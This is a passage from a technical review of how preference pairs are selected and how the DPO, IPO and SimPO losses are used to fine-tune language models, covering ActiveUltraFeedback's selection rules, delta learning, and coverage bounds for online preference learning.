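and InfoMax maximises $\bar p - \underline p$. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each response from within its interval and takes the highest. It then redraws all the scores until a different response comes out on top, and pairs the two winners. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and pairs it with the rival that threatens it most.

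Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for selecting pairs with a large quality gap. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) pairs the response that scores highest in one random draw with the response that scores lowest in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest $\bar p$, the most lopsided result the intervals allow.

### Four responses and three rules

Suppose a prompt has four responses, with these invented intervals: A from 2.0 to 3.0, B from 1.8 to 2.8, C from −2.0 to 2.0 and D from −3.0 to −1.0. A and B are reliably good, C is hard to judge and D is poor. The table shows what InfoMax, DTS and DRTS do with the six possible pairs.

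| Pair | Gap between midpoints | Plausible chance that the first wins | Width (InfoMax) | Chosen by DTS | Chosen by DRTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | 31% to 77% | 46 points | 100% | 0% |
| A, C | 2.5 | 50% to 99.3% | 49 points | 0% | 4% |
| B, C | 2.3 | 45% to 99.2% | 54 points | 0% | 2% |
| A, D | 4.5 | 95.3% to 99.8% | 4 points | 0% | 64% |
| B, D | 4.3 | 94.3% to 99.7% | 5 points | 0% | 30% |
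| C, D | 2.0 | 27% to 99.3% | 72 points | 0% | 0% |

InfoMax picks C and D, which have the two widest intervals, although neither response is good. In DTS, A scores highest in 68% of draws and B in the rest. C can't score highest, since its highest possible score equals A's lowest, so the redraws always end with A and B. The published algorithm picks a random partner after too many repeats, but the table doesn't account for this. DRTS also picks A or B as the highest-scoring response, but pairs it with the lowest-scoring response from a separate draw, which is D 94% of the time. MaxMinLCB would pick A and B here, like DTS, and DeltaUCB would pick A and D.

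DRTS therefore mostly collects labels that the ensemble can already predict. By the $p(1-p)$ measure, the label on A and D carries less than a fifth of the information of a label on an evenly matched pair. DRTS resembles APL in this respect, since APL picked the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

### Results with DPO

Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on each dataset and averaged its gains on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks out the better responses. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.01 is one percentage point. Before training, Tülu 3 8B SFT averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks.

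| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Mean score of chosen | Mean score of rejected | Gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
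| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

With DPO, the four rules that produce a wide gap gain more than twice as much as random choice, and the three bandit rules gain half as much or less. The comparison of DRTS with MaxMin is the clearest evidence for active selection. Their pairs are similar, but DRTS needs the judge to score only two responses per prompt, because the ensemble replaces the judge for the other 28.

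The learning curves come from models trained on subsets of each dataset. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs from random choice, the UltraFeedback rule or any bandit rule. The sixfold figure comes from this comparison, and it is a minimum because random choice never reached the same level within the 60,000 prompts.

Reward model performance rises more slowly with the number of pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, which is a third fewer pairs. Random pairs were already good training data for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to diversity.

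Part of the sixfold figure may come from the training schedule. Every DPO run made three passes through its data in batches of 32, with settings tuned on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Training therefore took about 940 steps on 10,000 pairs and about 5,600 on 60,000. Random pairs might have done better with settings tuned for them, and their results are much closer to those of the selected pairs under IPO and SimPO.

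### Why the bandit rules lose to random choice

DTS and MaxMinLCB find strong responses, as intended, and their chosen responses score higher (4.86) than those of any other rule except MaxMin. But they search for the best response by comparing strong candidates with each other, so the rejected response is almost as good. DPO then lowers the probability of a response worth imitating, and the two responses differ too little for the model to learn much else from the pair.

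InfoMax fails for a different reason. Large recent models nearly always get top scores, so the ensemble's intervals for them are narrow. Small, older models sometimes write a good answer but often don't, so their intervals are wide and InfoMax keeps selecting them. Its chosen responses score 3.67 on average, below the average of 4.04 for all responses in the random pairs. The InfoMax reward model still did at least as well as the random one, but the chosen responses are poor examples for a language model to learn from directly.

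DRTS succeeds even though its labels add little information to the ensemble, because DPO trains a separate language model. When DPO begins, every pair has the same weight, so the language model still learns from pairs whose winner the ensemble already predicts with high confidence.

### Checks on the result

The headline gains are somewhat too high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, with a standard deviation of 0.006 for both. One likely cause is that they tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best results after DPO. Even if all 12 were equally good, the best result would beat the average by about 0.010 through luck. They did no such search for the rules that don't use the ensemble.

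DRTS remains far ahead of random choice at +0.114, but is level with MaxMin. Its advantage for reward models disappears, with a five-seed average of +0.277 on RewardBench 2 against +0.278 for one run with random pairs. The best ensemble settings for reward models differed from those for DPO, which may explain some of that drop.

AlpacaEval 2 dominates the average because its scores change much more than those of the other benchmarks. In the five-seed results, it accounts for 61% of DRTS's lead over random choice, and TruthfulQA accounts for another 28%. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS still gains about twice as much as random choice (0.071 against 0.036). On IFEval, the two gain about the same (0.025 for DRTS and 0.028 for random choice).

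The candidate pool matters as much as the selection rule. In a separate test, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models and 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest. It gained 0.073 with the 15 smallest and only 0.017 with the 15 largest, which is less than random choice gained with the full pool. If every response is good, no rule can find a pair with a wide gap in quality. A developer who samples all the responses from one strong model may have the same problem.

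The ranking also held on three further collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, where DRTS gained 0.088 to 0.107 and random choice gained 0.033 to 0.052. But DeltaQwen beat both DRTS and DeltaUCB on all three, with gains of 0.124 to 0.149.

The labels came from a model whose scoring has almost no randomness, so the experiment provides little evidence about human annotators, who would disagree most on the close pairs that DTS selects. The study also did not reduce the amount of judging, because Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score every response in advance so that they could test many rules without repeating the scoring.

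### Preference pairs without labels

DeltaQwen adapts a method that Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* to train a model on the answers of weaker models. They hypothesise that a model can improve from a pair of responses even if the preferred one is no better than what it already writes, as long as the other is worse. Imitating the preferred response would not help, but the difference between the two shows a direction in which to improve.

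In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the pairs preferred two headings to three, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three, the number hardly changed. DPO had moved the model in the preferred direction, far beyond both examples, which is useful if the answers differ in quality but harmful if they differ in a quirk of style.

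In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Melikidze and colleagues. In each pair, they labelled the answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as preferred over the answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 preference data, which uses much larger models and GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o's own labels matched theirs on 80.5% of the pairs. Training with the GPT-4o labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so paying for them brought no overall gain.

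A proof for a simpler setting, logistic regression, suggests why weak teachers can help a strong student. Describe each model by a direction, and its skill by the cosine of the angle to the true direction: $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. To a first approximation, this improves the student if

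$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, the useful part is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves if $e$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $e$ is close to zero.

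The weak point is the word "unrelated". Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality, and in the same way on every prompt. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, that feature alone predicts the label with an accuracy of

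$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If bullet points appear in 80% of the larger model's answers and 40% of the smaller model's, a learner that relies only on bullet points is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models won't correct this shortcut. With many models, bullet points appear sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one, unless better models generally use them more.

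Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, which has answers from many models and labels from a judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they used data from single pairs of models instead, the average change was −0.1 points. For most of the models they tested, adding more generators recovered part of the difference, even though model size still determined which answer was labelled as preferred.

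This fits the result for DeltaQwen's reward model, which gained only 0.100, as if it had learned to recognise Qwen 3 32B. It fits less well with DeltaQwen's success under DPO, which extended to mathematics and following precise instructions. The two studies used different starting models and different versions of the DPO loss, and either difference could explain the conflict.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using the method in the DPO stage of a released model. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the Olmo pairs, which pair responses from Qwen 3 32B with responses from Qwen 3 0.6B, at first made a mixture-of-experts model less accurate. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. DPO helped once the developers switched off the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the sub-networks, so the problem seems to have been the training rather than the pairs.

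### What makes a pair useful

Geng and colleagues argue that the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses matters most. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered little once it matched that of the trained model's own responses. Two datasets made the trained model worse. In these, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the trained model's own, as in the pairs that DTS selects.

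The random pairs of Melikidze and colleagues have a gap of 1.0, which seems well past that threshold, but the two figures measure different things. A judge ranked the two responses in each random pair, so the gap is positive even when the two models are equally good on average. Geng and colleagues measured the average difference between two models, including the prompts on which the smaller model did better.

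Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, instead credit the quality of the chosen response. They prove that, if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO's loss is lowest at

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A response becomes more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, being twice as common multiplies its probability by about 1,000 before normalisation. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses must include good answers, while changes to the rejected ones often affect only answers that are already rare. The formula treats chosen and rejected responses alike, so this argument rests mainly on their experiments.

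These runs also start from the Tülu 3 checkpoint. Improving the chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was held roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

DTS has better chosen responses than DRTS but gains a fifth as much, so chosen quality can't be the whole explanation. Chosen quality also doesn't set a firm limit on performance. Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, and Pan and colleagues reached 36.5% with the best answers they had, although the two studies used different prompts. The results are compatible if a pair needs some minimum gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and beyond that minimum, chosen quality matters more than a wider gap. Every gap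 Pan and colleagues tested may have been above that minimum.

A third answer comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which found that the rejected response should be bad but not the worst available. The model in training wrote 200 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers selected seven per prompt: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They tested all 21 possible pairings on four models. The table shows some results from a larger run with 400 responses per prompt and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.

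| Chosen | Rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Best of 400 | 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% |
| Best of 400 | Mean | 48.2% |
| Best of 400 | 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% |
| Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | 45.2% |

The worst of 400 answers is an outlier, and Xiao and colleagues think training on such answers leads to overfitting. Training on the pairs with the worst answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) gives a related reason, which is that DPO's weight on pairs with a large gap fades. The weight fades only after the model has learned the difference, so this explains why such pairs stop helping sooner, but not why they would do harm.

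Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to reject the worst of five random answers and choose the best of all the answers. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. The exact point seems to matter little, since rejecting answers anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it gave 48% to 49%.

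The results of Melikidze and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out this sweet spot. MaxMin's rejected responses are worse than those of DRTS, and its single DPO run scored lower, but the difference disappears when that run is compared with the five-seed average. Their worst responses are also typical answers from weak models, whereas the worst of 400 answers from one model is rare for that model.

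For reasoning problems, it may matter surprisingly little whether the preferred solution is correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. Training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Accuracy also rose when the preference was reversed, and all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions ended between 71.9% and 73.0%.

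A difference in the quality of the reasoning did help. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate 16,500 pairs in which the preferred solution came from a larger model, then trained on the 5,000 with the widest gap in a given quality, such as how well each step follows from the last. This worked about as well as training on the full set. A wider gap between the two generators improved results in science and coding more than in mathematics, even though the training problems were mathematical. As with the filters for UltraFeedback, this selection reduced training time but not the number of judgements needed.

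## ActiveUltraFeedback under IPO and SimPO

The sixfold saving was measured on models trained with DPO. Melikidze and colleagues also used their nine datasets to train the same starting model with IPO and SimPO. The prompts, responses and labels stayed the same, so any change in the results comes from the loss or its training settings.

For six of the nine rules, the table shows the average gain across the four benchmarks and the average gap between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

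| Rule | Quality gap | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DTS | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |

DRTS leads random choice by 0.081 under DPO, 0.035 under IPO and 0.015 under SimPO. The UltraFeedback rule, which did worse than random choice under DPO, ties with DRTS under SimPO.

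### Changing the loss or changing the pairs

Switching from DPO to SimPO on the same 60,000 random pairs would raise the average gain by 0.120 without any new labels. Keeping DPO and replacing the random pairs with DRTS pairs would raise it by 0.081, or by 0.068 using the five-seed average for DRTS. SimPO on random pairs scored higher than DPO did on any of the nine datasets.

The two improvements overlap. If they were independent, DRTS with SimPO would gain about 0.247, but it gained 0.181.

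The remaining lead of 0.015 under SimPO is too small to count as evidence for selection. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated SimPO training with five random seeds, the average gain had a standard deviation of 0.015. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.021, and it would take about eight runs of each to reduce the standard error to half the observed lead. They treat differences of 0.008 as significant. That threshold suits DPO, where the standard deviation was 0.003 to 0.006, but is too lenient for SimPO. Under IPO the standard deviation was 0.011, so the lead of 0.035 is more convincing.

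In both cases, much of DRTS's lead over random choice comes from one benchmark. Under SimPO, half of it comes from TruthfulQA, where DRTS gained 0.162 and random choice gained 0.133. That difference is large compared with the benchmark's standard deviation of 0.006, so DRTS may have a real advantage there. Under IPO, about nine tenths of the lead comes from IFEval, where training on random pairs lowered the model's score by 0.099 and training on DRTS pairs raised it by 0.030.

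Some of the shrinkage was to be expected, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned the active rules on DPO results, and any gains that came from chance in that tuning wouldn't carry over to IPO or SimPO.

The quality gap also matters less under SimPO. With DPO, the four datasets with the widest gaps did far better than the rest. With SimPO, all six datasets with a gap of at least 0.9 gained between 0.145 and 0.181, with no clear relation between gap and gain. Random pairs from a mixed pool of 30 models already have a gap of 1.0, so a selection rule that widens it further adds little. The gap doesn't explain all the results, since MaxMinLCB gained only 0.007 under both IPO and SimPO even though its pairs have nearly the same average scores as those of DTS.

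### The claim about efficiency that survives

Under IPO and SimPO, the methods for selecting pairs differ more in their learning curves than in their final scores. With pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB, the model approached its best performance early and then levelled off. With pairs from random choice, the UltraFeedback rule or DTS, it reached a high score only on large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB therefore still help a developer who can collect only a small share of the 60,000 labels, but under SimPO they no longer produce a clearly better model when all the labels are used.

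The size of the saving under IPO and SimPO is unclear. For DPO, Melikidze and colleagues could compare 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs with 60,000 others, but for IPO and SimPO they report only that selection needed significantly fewer pairs, without giving a ratio. Any ratio would be unreliable, because it would depend on where two nearly flat curves reach the same score, and a single SimPO run can be off by as much as the final gap between them. In a plain-language summary for ICML, Melikidze and colleagues limit the claim of far fewer labels to "some settings", which fits the results better than a general claim of a sixfold saving.

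As with DPO, the training schedule may explain part of the early lead. IPO and SimPO made a single pass through the data, which took about 310 steps on 10,000 pairs and about 1,900 on the full dataset. The model may learn faster per step from wide-gap pairs. A developer with 10,000 random pairs could train on them for several more passes without collecting more labels, but the experiment doesn't test how much of the lead this would remove.

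### Results without AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 87% of the improvement from switching from DPO to SimPO on random pairs. The starting model had a win rate of 8%. With random pairs, DPO raised it to 16% and SimPO to 58%. The next table leaves out this benchmark and averages the gains on GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.036 | +0.027 | +0.057 |
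| UltraFeedback | +0.025 | +0.041 | +0.053 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.077 | +0.040 | +0.049 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.324 | +0.005 |
| DTS | +0.019 | +0.012 | −0.041 |
| DRTS | +0.083 | +0.064 | +0.070 |

On these three benchmarks, the choice of pairs matters more than the choice of loss. Switching from DPO to SimPO on random pairs adds 0.021, while switching from random pairs to DRTS under DPO adds 0.047. DRTS gains 0.064 to 0.071 depending on the loss (using the five-seed average of 0.071 for DPO), and random pairs gain less than 0.064 under every loss.

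SimPO's higher win rates came with losses on other benchmarks. Its models scored below the starting model on IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, for eight of the nine datasets, compared with two under DPO. In the most extreme case, training on DTS pairs with SimPO raised the win rate assigned by AlpacaEval 2's judge by 54 points but lowered scores by 15 points on IFEval and 6 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark.

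Neither average is obviously the right one, because AlpacaEval 2 dominates the full average but is also the only one of the four benchmarks that measures the quality of open-ended answers. A developer who mainly wants users to like the answers should look first at the choice of loss function, and one who wants accuracy and instruction following should look at the choice of preference pairs.

DeltaQwen, the rule that needs no labels, is less robust than it looked under DPO. Its average gain fell under IPO and rose slightly under SimPO, but in both cases it finished below random choice. The change is clearest on TruthfulQA, where its gain was 0.130 under DPO, 0.025 under IPO and 0.065 under SimPO. DeltaQwen therefore seems to work best with DPO, the loss its inventors tested it with.

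### The collapse of IPO on InfoMax pairs

IPO on InfoMax's pairs broke the model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.8% to 0.1%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.3% to 0.1%. The IFEval score fell from 71% to 40%. A broken model may still score 40% because nonsense text satisfies some of the instructions, such as a ban on commas. The TruthfulQA score rose by almost 10 points. The common multiple-choice version scores the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so a model can do well on it without being able to write coherent text.

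The labels were sound, since a reward model trained on the same pairs did slightly better than one trained on random pairs. The value of $\tau$ used for IPO may be part of the cause. IPO limits the gap between two responses to a target that depends on $\tau$. Melikidze and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$, which sets the target at 50 for every pair, however close the two responses are in quality. A model can reach such a gap by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, and the preferred response may become less likely too.

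This can't be the full explanation, because DTS and MaxMinLCB chose pairs that were even closer in quality and IPO did not collapse on them. Those two methods mostly selected responses from strong models, whereas InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, erratic ones, and forcing a wide gap between two poor responses may do more damage. The collapse may also have been one unlucky run. Melikidze and colleagues report no repeat on this dataset, and their five-seed test of IPO, apparently on the original UltraFeedback pairs, doesn't show how often training fails on other pairs. A loss that is stable on ordinary data can still fail on data from an unusual selection rule.

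### Loss functions and training settings

The experiments used very different settings for the three losses, so they don't establish that SimPO and IPO make better use of random pairs than DPO does.

| | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | β = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | β = 2, γ = 1.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps on 60,000 pairs | about 5,600 | about 1,900 | about 1,900 |
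| Combinations of settings tried | 12 | 32 | 96 |

Melikidze and colleagues tuned each loss on the original UltraFeedback pairs and then applied the best settings to all nine datasets. DPO had the coarsest search, with three learning rates spaced a factor of 20 to 25 apart, and these did not include the rate that worked best for IPO and SimPO. That rate was the lowest tried for those two losses, so a lower one might have worked better.

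One possible explanation, based on the form of the losses, is that a pair's effect on the model fades sooner under DPO than under IPO or SimPO. With these settings, the push on a pair falls to half its initial strength when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 11 for DPO and 25 for IPO. SimPO has no reference model, but for two 300-token responses that start with equal average log-probabilities, the push halves only when their total log-probabilities differ by about 250. IPO and SimPO can therefore change the model more using pairs with a modest difference in quality. The AlpacaEval 2 gains on random pairs follow the same order, at 0.077 for DPO, 0.415 for IPO and 0.496 for SimPO.

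The DPO search counts against this explanation because it included $\beta = 0.01$. At that value the push halves at a gap of 110, well beyond IPO's 25, but DPO did no better on the original pairs than with $\beta = 0.1$. Its average gain on those pairs was about 0.035 over five seeds, compared with 0.106 for IPO and 0.095 for SimPO, apparently on the same pairs. Slower fading may still help at a learning rate the search didn't test.

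Memorisation may also explain why DPO benefits so much from selected pairs. DPO training used each pair three times, and a model that memorises the winner of a close pair learns little that applies to other prompts. It learns a more general difference from a pair with a wide gap, so repetition would do less harm. But the search also compared one pass with three, and three passes worked better on pairs much like the random ones, which is evidence against this explanation.

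SimPO drops the reference model and divides by length, but these features explain less of its gain on random pairs than one might expect, because IPO does neither in its published form and also gained far more than DPO. IPO and SimPO share a low learning rate and a single pass in this experiment. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the schedule would require training DPO on the random and DRTS pairs with one pass at a learning rate of 0.000005.

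### The three losses with a common schedule

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared DPO, IPO and SimPO under more equal conditions in *RePO*. They trained every model for one pass in batches of 128 and tried the same four learning rates for each loss. They were promoting their own loss, so they had no obvious reason to favour any of these three over the others. They built the data as Meng and colleagues did, keeping the best and worst of five responses from the starting model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

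| Starting model | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral instruct, 7B | 19.0% | 20.3% | 22.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3 instruct, 8B | 24.0% | 40.2% | 35.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3 instruct, 8B, stronger judge | 24.0% | 48.2% | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2 instruct, 9B | 48.7% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 72.4% |

SimPO beat DPO by 2 to 10 points here, but by 42 points on random pairs and 26 on DRTS pairs in the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues. IPO did worse than DPO in three of the four rows here, but beat it by 34 points on random pairs in theirs. If the form of the loss were the main cause of those large differences, they should appear here too, at least in part. The comparison therefore suggests that the training settings were the main cause, particularly for IPO.

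The comparison isn't decisive, because the data and the models also differed. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, and selecting pairs this way reduces the difference between losses. The starting models were also much stronger than Tülu 3 8B SFT on this benchmark, which left less room for improvement. The search was again uneven, with 96 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO, so SimPO had more chances of a lucky result. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended answers, DPO scored slightly higher than SimPO in the last two rows.

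The two rows for Llama-3 let us compare the effects of loss and data separately. Wu and colleagues tested these models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics. The averages for the three losses were between 65.3 and 65.9 with the first judge's labels, and between 70.1 and 70.3 with the stronger judge's. Better labels thus raised the average by more than four points, while the choice of loss changed it by at most 0.6. Most of the improvement came from GSM8K, where DPO lowered accuracy from 69% to 50% with the first judge's labels but raised it to 73% with the stronger judge's. The data also mattered more than the loss in the ActiveUltraFeedback results when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded.

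Wu and colleagues also found that SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose as they increased $\beta$ from 1 to 10. Melikidze and colleagues tried only 2 and 2.5, so a larger $\beta$ might have improved SimPO's results further on their datasets, whether the pairs were random or selected.

The paper's own loss, RePO, is what SimPO becomes when $\beta$ is extremely large. Each pair affects the model at full strength until the preferred response leads by a fixed margin in average log-probability per token, after which it has no effect. In one run of 467 steps, 48% of the pairs had passed the margin by step 200 and 58% by step 400. RePO still matched or slightly beat SimPO in all four set-ups, so a model can do well even when about half of its pairs have no effect late in training.

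That doesn't mean that half of the labels were unnecessary, because a developer needs them to identify the redundant pairs, as with filtering. Which pairs are redundant also changes as the model learns, and some of the pairs that RePO ignores at step 400 helped to train the model at step 50.

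## Online DPO with random and with selected pairs

In online DPO, the model being trained writes its own responses, whereas other models wrote all the responses in the ActiveUltraFeedback datasets before training began. At each step, the model answers a prompt twice, a judge labels the pair, and the usual DPO loss updates the model before it answers the next prompt. Even without any selection, online DPO often does better than DPO on a fixed dataset, so a selection rule has to improve on an already strong baseline.

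### Coverage

Suppose the reference model gives the best answer to a prompt once in 10,000 samples, and that this answer's reward is 1 higher than any other's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model multiplies the odds of that answer by about 22,000, so it gives the answer 69% of the time. A developer who samples 1,000 pairs of responses to this prompt from the reference model has an 82% chance of never seeing the best answer.

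Coverage is the extent to which the collected responses include those the best policy would give. One measure is the best policy's probability of giving a response divided by the sampling policy's. A high ratio means poor coverage.

| Sampling model's probability of the best answer | Ratio | Expected appearances in 1,000 pairs | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 0.2 | 82% |
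| 0.1% | 690 | 2 | 14% |
| 1% | 69 | 20 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 200 | almost 0 |

A fixed dataset from the reference model stays in the top row of the table no matter how long training lasts. With online collection, the data can move to lower rows because each update changes the model that generates the next batch.

A model can shift toward the best answer before ever producing it, if that answer resembles others it has learned about. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes three responses with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the training data compare only the last two, with (½, ½) preferred. The model learns to give the first feature more weight than the second, so (1, 0), which is not in the data, gets the highest score. If all three start at 33% and the preferred response gains a lead of 2 in log-probability over the rejected one,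 the unseen response rises to 87% and the preferred one falls to 12%. The preferred response can therefore become less likely even as the model improves.

It can also be a bad one, and Song and colleagues' coverage argument starts from that case. Suppose there are again three responses, but the reference model never produces the third, so no label involves it. DPO's implicit rewards for the other two are nearly right, each too low by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which may be nonsense. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, but the DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it is computed only on responses in the dataset.

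DPO and IPO provably have no performance guarantee unless the reference model covers every response that any policy might give. RLHF needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures that divergence on responses from the current model. In this proof, RLHF learns its reward model from a fixed set of labels, so its advantage comes from fresh responses rather than fresh labels.

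Their method, HyPO, applies the same idea to DPO. It trains on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty that it calculates on unlabelled responses from the current model. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, with KL divergences of 49 and 69 respectively. Both methods used the same labels, so HyPO improved sample efficiency without selection or extra annotation.

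### Labels needed with fixed and with fresh responses

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how many labels online collection can save. They study log-linear models and write $R$ for the largest distance in parameters allowed between the reference model and the best one. They measure coverage through features instead of probabilities: $C$ is the factor by which the sampling model's feature covariance would have to grow to match the best model's in every direction, taking the worst sampling model within distance $R$. To bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of labels is of the order

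$$n_{\text{offline}} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

The offline bound holds for any method that learns only from labelled pairs sampled from the reference model, so replacing DPO with another loss cannot avoid it. The bound describes the worst case, in which the reference model almost never gives a response that matters.

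The proof for online DPO follows the error from one round to the next. If the current model is at a distance $r_k$ from the best one, a batch of $n$ labels brings the next model to within

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n}}$$

where $A$ collects the constants and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage within distance $r$. A smaller error means better coverage, and better coverage makes the next batch more informative. Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the fastest growth possible, $\sqrt{A/n} = 0.02$ and the starting distance is 5. The limit on the error falls to 3.0 after one round, then to 0.39, 0.03 and 0.02. If the developer had spent all four batches on pairs from the reference model, the limit would be 1.5.

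The guarantee holds only if the first batch is large enough. With a quarter as many labels per round, the limit after one round would be 5.9, which is further away than the starting point. Both methods need roughly $C$ labels before they learn anything, but with the offline method, poor coverage also raises the number of labels needed for every further increase in precision. The table applies the two formulas with $R = 5$ and leaves out constants.

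| Coverage C | Permitted error | Offline labels | Online labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 | 23,000 |
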